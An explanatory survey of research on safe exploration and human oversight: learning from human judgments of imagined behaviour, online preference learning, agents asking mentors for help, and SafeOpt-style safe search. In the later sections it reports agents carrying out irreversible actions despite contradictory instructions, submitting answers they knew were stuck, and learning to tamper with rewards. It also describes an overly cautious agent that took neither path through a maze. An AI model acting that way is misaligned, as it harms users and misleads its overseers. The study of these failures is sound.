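This setting was easy for the method. The users were programs that always gave the right label. Reddy and colleagues wrote the environment model for this task by hand, set λ to zero, and deliberately put the trap where the baselines would rarely find it. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, the baselines did as well as ReQueST or better. Questions about imagined behavior are most valuable when the system will face situations its training doesn't cover.

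### A trial with human judges

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent had to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena, which it saw from a first-person view. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks set a standard agent's reward, so pushing a block meant tampering with the reward.

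Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe. Their 15,000 recordings trained the environment model. Contractors then spent ten hours judging 700 imagined clips, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the other 200 had especially high or low predicted rewards.

In the version with the cliff, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. All the falls during its training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate only two apples on average. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent mostly pushed the blocks, and only the ReQueST agent learned to do the task.

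The form of the judgments mattered a great deal. With the simple labels from the 2019 experiments, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because an apple disappeared in only about ten of the 500 random clips. With judgments drawn as curves, the reward model could learn from every clip. But the curves also rewarded the agent for standing next to an apple forever, so the researchers had to program in a bonus for eating it.

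People spent about 94 percent of their time exploring the arena and only 6 percent judging clips. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 judged clips. The environment model was the weaker part. When the blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, it generated them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had to make sure they were visible. Its predictions were good enough for contractors to judge short clips, but not accurate enough over a whole episode for the researchers to check the finished agent in simulation before using it.

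An inaccurate environment model can mislead even a perfect judge. If it shows a robot setting a cup down safely when the cup would really fall, the overseer will correctly label the clip as safe even though the real behavior would be unsafe. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since every label has the same fault. Rahtz and colleagues add that some situations go from safe to unsafe almost instantly, such as when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which leaves few near-accidents for people to label. They suggest that an environment model could learn from dropped plastic cups instead, if it generalizes well enough.

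### Fresh judgments for language models

Overseers can judge a language model's ordinary replies without an environment model, because they read exactly what a user would receive. Developers can therefore collect judgments on new replies throughout training, before any user sees them. They can also train on a fixed set of comparisons (offline training). However, overseers still don't see what a reply leads to, and judging an agent's computer commands may require a simulated machine.

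"Online" training can mean collecting new human judgments during training, or only having the model write new replies for an existing reward model to score. Song and colleagues study reinforcement learning of the second kind and find that even this has an advantage over direct preference optimization (DPO). They prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the base policy gives every possible reply a reasonable probability, while reinforcement learning needs good coverage only of the policies within its KL limit. They also modified DPO to measure its divergence on newly written replies, as reinforcement learning does, and this version outperformed standard DPO at summarizing posts and on general chat benchmarks. But neither method added human judgments, so the reward model's errors remained.

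In the other kind of online training, someone judges the new replies. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of DPO that works this way. The current policy writes pairs of replies, a judge picks the better of each pair, and the policy learns from these choices before writing the next batch. Leaving out constants and minor factors, this method needs the following number of judgments.

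| Method | Judgments needed | If C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All replies from the base policy | C/ε² | 100,000 |
| Replies from the improving policy | The larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε² | 3,700 |

Here C is a version of the coverage coefficient, which is high when the base policy rarely does what the best policy does. ε is the permitted error in the policy's parameters, and R limits how far those parameters can be from the base policy's.

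The saving comes from better coverage in each new batch. The first batch contains few good replies, but training on it improves the policy enough to write more of them. The next batch has more comparisons between good replies, which are needed for fine distinctions. A fixed dataset keeps the same small share of good replies throughout. Both methods still need about C judgments before they can make progress. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting the most judgments early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

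They also tested this on a small language model that summarized online posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Training on fresh comparisons kept improving the summaries over five rounds, while offline training soon leveled off and then sometimes made them worse. However, offline training used the first round's comparisons five times, so training on fresh comparisons also had five times as many judgments. The experiment therefore shows that continued judging helps, but not how much more a fresh judgment helps than a reused one.

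### Searching for a one-in-a-million answer

Needing about C judgments at the start is a serious obstacle when the best answer is very rare. Suppose the base policy gives it once in a million replies, and overseers would recognize it immediately. By the formula for pass@k, the system has to write about 3 million replies to have a 95 percent chance of giving it at least once. If overseers judged the replies in pairs, at one minute per pair, the 1.5 million comparisons would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A good reward model could screen out most of the replies, but only if it already scored the rare answer well.

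Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because the system asks only about whatever it happens to sample. They prove that it can fail even when there are just two possible answers. If the KL penalty is β times the divergence, there are base policies for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 0.125 below the best achievable value for

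½ × e^(1/(8β))

rounds of judgment. That is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01 and 36 billion when β = 0.005.

Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus. In each round, the system samples one reply from its current policy and one from the base policy, and a judge picks the better one. The system then updates its policy to minimize

preference loss + α × sum of ln new(y) over the replies y sampled from the base policy

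The preference loss is the usual DPO loss, which is low when the policy fits the judgments so far. The bonus term is lower when the policy gives less probability to replies that the base policy has already supplied. The policy must then give more probability to other replies, so it tries ones that the judgments haven't ruled out. If one of them is good, the system has found an improvement, and if it is bad, the next judgment helps rule it out. Setting α to zero removes the bonus.

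Leaving out factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies, the judgments XPO needs grow in proportion to

coverability / (acceptable shortfall)²

Coverability is the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution could provide for all the candidate policies. With two possible answers, sampling each half the time gives a coverability of at most 2. Passive sampling needs many more samples if the base policy gives one of the answers only once in a million replies, but that rarity doesn't affect this bound.

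XPO can't always keep the number of judgments this low. If there are a million unrelated answers and only one is excellent, coverability can reach a million, because judging one answer reveals nothing about the rest. The bonus reduces the number of judgments most when answers fall into a few kinds, or share features so that one judgment helps predict many others. Even with the bonus, finding a policy that explores well still takes computation.

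In a small test of XPO, Xie and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using another model as the judge. The trained model won 29.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, against 27.3 percent for a model trained the same way without XPO's bonus. They caution that changing the random seed can shift win rates by three or four percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

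XPO seeks out the uncertain replies that the pessimistic methods described earlier avoid. Developers can use both approaches if an optimistic policy writes replies for overseers and a separate, pessimistic one writes replies for users.

### Which comparisons to pay for

Because human judgments are slow and expensive, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about pairs of replies that are nearly equal in quality. In the standard model of preferences, a judge's choice between two replies provides information about their difference in quality in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge chooses a given one. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when the judge would choose one reply 90 percent of the time, so the even pair provides nearly three times as much information.

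But information about an evenly matched pair may be of little use, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good replies the system gives. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) therefore directs questions toward the uncertain differences in quality that matter most for improving the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) likewise separates finding the best reply from choosing the most informative pair, and reports that its choices of pairs trained better models than fixed rules did. Other papers address the amount or type of judgment. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates an exploration bonus from past comparisons, and *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed budget between different kinds of human judgment.

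The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with fewer than 20,000 judgments and matched offline training with 200,000. They say earlier methods had reported savings of two to five times. Their reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and they use that estimate to choose which replies to compare. By extrapolation, they expect a million judgments to match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. The judgments in these experiments came from a separate reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices.

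*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons carefully. The study trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on fresh replies, using either random pairs or pairs picked by an uncertainty-based method. The method didn't consistently improve win rates, and it made each cycle of questions and training take about 20 times as long. It did help one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

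These results may not conflict. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, and it includes the effects of fresh replies and of a change that keeps long training runs from collapsing. Oh and colleagues used fresh replies in both conditions, so they measured only the effect of selection. They also tested just one selection method, which looks for prompts with varied replies and then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality, the opposite of the advice to ask about near-ties. Twenty times the computing might be worthwhile when each judgment takes an expert an hour, but not when another AI model is the judge.

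### When overseers misjudge what they see

Overseers searching for a one-in-a-million answer can make mistakes. If they wrongly rate one ordinary reply in 1,000 as excellent, they will accept about 1,000 ordinary replies for every excellent one. A second overseer with the same error rate would reduce those 1,000 mistakes to about one if the two overseers' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be for slick answers, because what fools the first overseer is likely to fool the second.

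Repeated training then builds the mistakes into the policy. Kim and colleagues assume the judge is accurate, and note that otherwise the policy will converge to whatever the judge prefers. Oh and colleagues saw a similar effect with a weak AI judge, which preferred some of their models in more than 90 percent of comparisons even though those models' accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points.

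People may be unable to judge some behavior, however clearly a system presents it. Reddy and colleagues cite managing a public transit system and planning a long series of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards that are harmful precisely because people can't recognize them. Both teams point to methods that help people judge complex behavior, and Rahtz and colleagues name debate as one.

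## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Overseers can't anticipate every situation, so a deployed system can ask a mentor what to do when it meets an unfamiliar one. The mentor's answer settles that decision and adds to the evaluated data, so the system may be able to act alone in similar situations later.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the need for a mentor with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). Nothing in the learner's experience distinguishes them. Choosing at random leads to Hell half the time, and a rule that favors one action does worse if that action is the one that leads to Hell. Trying an action would show where it leads, but by then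 it is too late to choose again.

In general, any untried action might lead to Heaven or Hell. Forbidding all untried actions keeps the learner out of Hell but may also keep it out of Heaven.

Most learning theory assumes that every mistake is recoverable, for example because the environment resets after each attempt. Another approach is to judge a learner only on how well it does from its current situation. By that standard, a learner in a trap it can't escape performs perfectly if no action there would earn more. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that learners designed to meet such standards across many kinds of environment try actions at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

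### When the system asks

The method of Plaut and colleagues depends on carrying advice over from one situation to similar ones. They describe each situation by n numbers, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two situations. They then assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor would take some action in situation s′, then taking it in situation s instead of the mentor's own choice there satisfies

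added chance of catastrophe ≤ L × distance between s and s′

where L is a constant and a catastrophe is any irreparable error. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's advice about one probably suits the other. At each step, the system does the following.

1. A default learner proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
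2. The system looks through the unfamiliar situations it has asked about and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance r away, or if there isn't one, the system asks the mentor and does what the mentor shows.
4. Otherwise, the system takes the proposed action.
5. At a few randomly chosen steps, the system also asks what the mentor would do and uses the answer to improve the default learner.

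The check in step 2 covers both the situation and the action. If the mentor braked in every similar situation and the default learner proposes accelerating, the system asks for help even if the road is familiar. Whenever the system acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance r, so a mistake adds at most L × r to the chance of catastrophe.

### The guarantee and its three reductions

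Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the system's, with both starting from the same state. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, a system that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of about T. In their main theorem, they prove that both the regret and the number of questions the system asks grow more slowly than T. As T increases, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question therefore both approach zero.

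The proof starts with an easy problem in which the learner sees the mentor's answer at every step and no mistake is permanent. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class, the number of mistakes standard algorithms make grows only with the logarithm of T. Three reductions then extend this result to harder problems.

1. **Fewer answers.** The learner sees the mentor's answer at only about k randomly chosen steps. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it makes about T/k mistakes.
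2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** The system adds the distance check. Each mistake now adds at most L × r to the chance of catastrophe, so all of them together add about L × r × T/k.
3. **Earning reward.** A mistake can move the system onto a permanently worse path, but the loss can't exceed the reward available in T steps. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total from the second reduction.

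Suppose n = 1, L = 1 and T is a million. Plaut and colleagues' formulas give r = 0.001 and k = 32,000. The system makes about 32 mistakes, which together add about 0.032 to the chance of catastrophe. Multiplying that by the million steps gives a regret of about 32,000.

### What each extra dimension costs

For n dimensions, the bound on regret grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The bound on questions has the same exponent but also a factor that grows as Dⁿ, where D is the largest distance between any two situations the system meets. This factor reflects the number of regions of size r needed to cover the space. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its figures for regret also apply to questions when D is 1.

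| Dimensions (n) | Bound for a million steps | Share of steps | Steps needed to reach a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

If D is 2 and n is 10, Dⁿ is 1,024, so the bound on questions exceeds the number of steps and guarantees nothing. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem would be useless for driving unless a few numbers captured everything that matters.

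Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound has the same exponent as that of an earlier method by Ortner and Ryabko, which assumed that every mistake was recoverable. This suggests that the regret comes more from the size of the space than from caution. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a record of past decisions, instead of learning everything by asking questions, could improve the bounds significantly.

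### Why some mentors are too complicated to learn from

Local generalization alone isn't enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that, in general, a system must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor would never cause one.

Their construction places situations on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the line is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the system meets a million random points on it. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and falls to zero at the section's edges. The mentor knows the safe action in every section, but an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

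If the system asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The proof requires more sections than questions but fewer than steps. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even a system that was always wrong would survive at least about 61 percent of the time.

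This result does not apply to the positive theorem, which limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. In the construction, the mentor makes 10,000 unrelated choices, and would make more in a longer run. The 2024 paper also gave a method that avoids catastrophe when the mentor's policy is simple enough. Its bound on the number of questions, again ignoring constants, was 100,000 for a million steps in one dimension and 720,000 in ten dimensions. It left open whether a system could also earn high reward, a question the 2025 paper answered.

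### Matching the mentor or surpassing the mentor

A system with zero regret against a mediocre mentor performs only as well as that mentor. In the four-answer example, if the mentor always gives good answers, worth 0.7, the standard is 0.7, even though excellent answers are worth 0.9. The system in the 2025 paper also learns only from the mentor's answers and doesn't use rewards, so nothing directs it toward better answers.

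Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning measures regret against the best possible policy. The mentor must never take an action that leads to a trap and must take the best action in every state with probability above p, but can otherwise perform badly. The system begins with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behavior.

1. At the start of each interval, choose a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. Adopt the policy that would be best if it were true.
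2. Before taking an action, check all the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor has some chance of taking the action under every one of them, take it.
3. If the mentor would never take the action under at least one hypothesis, let the mentor act instead.
4. Update the probabilities using the result, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff η.

The mentor takes only safe actions, so the system can safely take any action the mentor might take. It learns from consequences which of these actions is best, and can then take that one every time. A system that always defers to the mentor does no better than the mentor, even when all the actions are safe and the mentor picks among them at random.

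The system consults the mentor only when the answer will help it decide between hypotheses. Each consultation provides at least roughly η × p nats of information, and the initial uncertainty is ln N nats, so the average number of consultations is at most about

ln N / (η × p)

With ten hypotheses and a cutoff of 0.01, this is about 2,300 if the mentor takes the best action 10 percent of the time. It rises to 230,000 if the mentor takes the best action once in 1,000 times, which is how often the base policy gives an excellent answer.

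Kosoy's system can reach the optimum only because the mentor sometimes acts optimally, so its performance is limited by the mentor's best behavior rather than the mentor's average. The safety assumption is also strict. If the mentor is a surgeon who, when tired, makes a fatal error once in a million operations, the assumption fails and the system could treat the fatal action as safe.

The proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues object that a real system almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. The bounds also worsen quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring constants, the guarantee on reward is meaningful only if the planning horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

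*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows much more complicated environments. Its agent keeps just enough of its most probable world models to cover a fraction β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor. It asks if the sampled mentor's expected reward in the sampled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

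The second condition protects against catastrophes that nobody has described. For any event that has never happened, the agent considers a model that matches reality until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can be evidence against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays under consideration, and the agent either avoids causing the event or lets the mentor decide. Once the mentor has caused the event without disaster, that model no longer fits the evidence and stops deterring the agent.

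Unlike the pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when its models of the mentor disagree, the 2020 agent seeks reward, so it can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

| Method | Performance in the long run | When the system asks | Main restriction |
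|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Approaches the mentor's | No similar case supports the proposed action | Needs an accurate measure of similarity |
| Kosoy | Approaches the best possible | Under some hypothesis, the mentor would never take the action | Finite states, actions and hypotheses |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least approaches the mentor's | The mentor might do much better, or every policy might end in disaster | Intractable, with no bound for any finite time |

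### Mentors, similarity and time

All three methods need a mentor who can act well in the situation at hand. This excludes people who can judge an answer but not produce it, such as someone who could check Cole's factors but never find them. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Developers could instead let the mentor approve or veto the system's own proposals. That would permit behavior beyond the mentor's ability, but Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who is relied on to intervene may fail to recognize a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

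Measuring similarity is at least as difficult. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, the measure has to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. Plaut and colleagues require only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not a full description of what matters, but they compare even this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. In robot experiments by Rudner and colleagues, neural networks trained by imitation became more certain in unfamiliar situations, which is when a system should ask for help.

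The theorems also assume that help is instantaneous, because the mentor acts within the same step. If a car makes ten decisions per second and its mentor needs five seconds to respond, the answer arrives 50 decisions late. The car would have to detect the problem early enough to wait safely, and stopping on a highway may be dangerous.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Recent experiments test whether language-model agents notice that they need help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated human for the missing information. The simulated human was another language model that answered only relevant questions. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts.

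| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. If an agent has a 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps, and those chances are independent, it finds all four only 14 percent of the time.

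The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often, but in 45 percent of one class of failures it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When Claude could ask questions but not explore the database, it found only 11 percent of the gaps. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, so a model that asked questions only at the start would have missed them.

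Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. They tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

An irreversible action is usually more serious than missing information, and *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how agents handle such actions. An automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse the other or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 81 percent of the tasks they should carry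 out and 59 percent of those they should not.

The models were hardly more cautious when an action would change something. Of the tasks they should have declined, they declined 63 percent of those that involved such an action and 62 percent of those that only asked for information. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In tasks where the warning appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had received it. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would not fix these failures, because the agents had the evidence and continued.

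Skill at completing tasks did not carry over to knowing when to stop. A model's success on one task in a pair had little relation to its success on the other. All the models dated from May 2026 or earlier. Some newer ones may do better, since abstention had already improved between generations of Claude and Gemini models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare agents with the best possible rule for asking. If the agent can estimate its chance of being right, it should ask whenever

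chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as an unnecessary question, an agent should ask for help when it is less than 75 percent sure it is right. Eight models that weren't told how bad errors were relative to questions behaved as if their thresholds ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent, and a model's size did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-mini tended to act when it was at least 53 percent likely to be right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91 percent. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the cases tested.

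Telling models the costs and letting them reason at length raised the share of correct decisions from 65 to 87 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 62 to 79 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen on worked examples of the calculation, and it made almost no errors, even on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. But each prompt included an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that estimate, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

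The model had therefore learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own reliability. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyzes a weaker model that decides when to hand its work to a stronger one, and its bound on regret likewise depends on how accurately the weaker model estimates its chance of success. The required accuracy rises with the stakes. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 99.99 percent. An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time but estimates 99.99 percent would act when it should ask, and its expected loss would be ten times that of asking.

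## Widening the permitted behavior in stages

For some decisions there is no mentor to ask. Physicians who treat spinal injuries with implanted electrodes may not know which of many stimulation settings will help a patient most, and some settings cause pain. They can start with a setting they know is safe, try a slightly different one, and use the result to decide how far to go next. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turns this practice into an algorithm called SafeOpt and works out how far it can safely move from its starting point.

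### Small steps from a safe start

SafeOpt searches for the option with the highest score but tries only options that score at least h, the safety threshold. It needs at least one safe option to start from, and a number L that limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between options. It then repeats four steps.

1. Use the results so far to calculate a range of plausible scores for every option. SafeOpt does this with a Gaussian process, which is less certain the further an option is from those already tried.
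2. Permit any option so close to a permitted one that it would stay above the threshold even in the worst case.
3. Among the permitted options, list those that might be the best and those whose results might open up new options.
4. Try the listed option whose score is most uncertain.

In step 2, a permitted option x opens up a new option x′ if

lowest plausible score of x − L × distance between x and x′ ≥ h

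Suppose a physician controls the stimulation with a dial that runs from 0 to 10. The patient's score must stay at or above 2, and turning the dial by one unit changes it by at most 1. Each measurement is accurate to within 0.2. The physician knows that a setting of 1 is safe.

| Trial | Setting | Measured score | Worst case | Highest setting permitted afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 + (3.0 − 2) = 2.0 |
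| 2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 + (3.6 − 2) = 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 + (3.2 − 2) = 4.8 |

Setting 1 has a true score of at least 3.0. The dial would have to move at least one full unit for the score to fall to 2, so every setting up to 2.0 is safe. The second trial scores higher and extends the safe range to 3.6. The third scores lower than the second but still extends the range to 4.8.

Sui and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold, then with a high probability that the user can set, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually comes within a chosen error ε of the best option it can safely reach. The number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of reachable options and to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many trials.

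Later versions keep this structure. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes StageOpt, which first enlarges the permitted set and then searches it for the best option.

### Stopping at the first gap

Suppose the patient's true score peaks at 4.0 at setting 3, falls to 2 at setting 5, stays below 2 between settings 5 and 6, and then rises to 5.0 at setting 9. The physician can go no further after the third trial. Setting 4.8 has a score of 2.2, so its worst case is 2.0 and it permits no new settings. Better measurements could bring the limit closer to 5 but never past it, because a setting with a score of s permits only settings within s − 2 units. For one of those to be unsafe, the score would have to fall by more than s − 2 over that distance, which is faster than the maximum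 of 1 per unit.

The ceiling therefore keeps the physician at setting 3, where the result is 1.0 lower than at setting 9. Further trials can't close that gap without outside information. If a mentor or a good simulation established that setting 8 is safe, one trial there would measure 4.0 and permit every setting from 6.2 to 9.8, including the best one.

Sui and colleagues say that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the best option overall. They tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each. An ordinary search method with no safety threshold found higher scores on average than the best SafeOpt could have reached, and the difference directly measures the performance lost to the restriction. The ordinary method also tried a number of unsafe options.

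They also tested a method that stayed within the permitted set but always tried the option that might score highest. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre options at the edge of the set whose results would have allowed better ones into the set. A cautious system may therefore have to test options it will never use, in order to expand what it is permitted to do.

In a test based on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries, the method with no threshold soon chose a stimulation setting below the safety threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings first. When the researchers applied SafeOpt to film recommendations, it did occasionally suggest a film the user rated below the threshold.

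### A safe way back

The physician can turn the dial back after any trial, but a robot that drives into a crater may be unable to get out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to sequences of decisions. The method lets a robot enter a new place only if the place is safe and the robot can reach it and return through safe places.

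They tested it on a simulated rover, using height data from a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover couldn't leave. A real Mars rover has to make some of these decisions alone, because it can travel 20 meters before new instructions arrive from Earth.

| Exploration method | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Safely explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach |
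| No safe way back required | Soon got stuck |
| No limit on slope | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for trials that open up new ground | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The problem was simpler than most that robots face, because each move took the rover to a predictable place and only the height of the ground was uncertain.

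### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the assumed limit on how fast scores can change. Suppose the physician assumes a limit of 1 per unit when the true limit is 3. After the first trial, SafeOpt permits setting 2, where the score could be as low as 3.0 − 3 = 0. The first result doesn't reveal the error, since a score of 3.2 at setting 1 fits both limits. Turchetta and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee safety without some prior knowledge of how safety varies, for instance if it can change abruptly.

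Assuming too high a limit reduces capability instead. If the physician assumes 3 per unit when the true limit is 1, the first trial permits only settings within a third of a unit of setting 1. If the dial moves in half-unit steps, the physician could never leave setting 1.

Caution can also keep a system from finding a safe route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated maze with two paths to a goal. The short path carries a small risk of a very high cost, while the long path has a fixed, acceptable cost. A cautious agent took neither. The researchers think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the mistake. Their remedy steers exploration toward uncertain actions that might have high rewards and low costs. It encourages safety during training but doesn't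 guarantee it, so it is better suited to training in simulators than on patients.

Some researchers do without L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) relies on the Gaussian process alone to decide which controller settings are safe for small flying robots. This approach still assumes smoothness, because the Gaussian process has its own settings for how quickly scores can vary. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune those settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

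The proofs also require far more caution than the experiments used. If users accept a 5 percent chance of ever trying something unsafe, the proofs for SafeOpt and the rover require plausible ranges that extend more than 360 standard deviations either way after 100 measurements, so hardly anything would qualify as safe. Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations. By the model's estimate, a move at the edge of the permitted set then has about an 8 percent chance of exceeding the slope limit. They left some room for error by setting that limit at 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30. The experiment therefore suggests that the method can work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

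### When the system doesn't know what its actions do

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the effects of the system's actions are known in advance. The system has to learn how a machine responds to its actions while keeping the expected harm from each run, such as collision damage, below a limit.

1. Generate many possible models of how the machine behaves.
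2. Adjust each model to fit the data collected so far.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within the cost limit, with some margin, under every one of the models. The policy must also be uncertain enough in its effects to teach the system something.
4. Run the policy, add the results to the data, and repeat from step 2. Stop when no permitted policy would teach the system enough, then choose the permitted policy with the highest predicted reward.

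This works like the pessimistic imitator, which also permits only what every plausible model allows, but the models here describe a machine instead of a mentor. At least one of them has to be close to the truth. If one number describes the machine's state and a random model has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, about 300 models give 95 percent confidence that at least one is. With four numbers, the chance falls to one in 100 million, and the same confidence takes about 300 million models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

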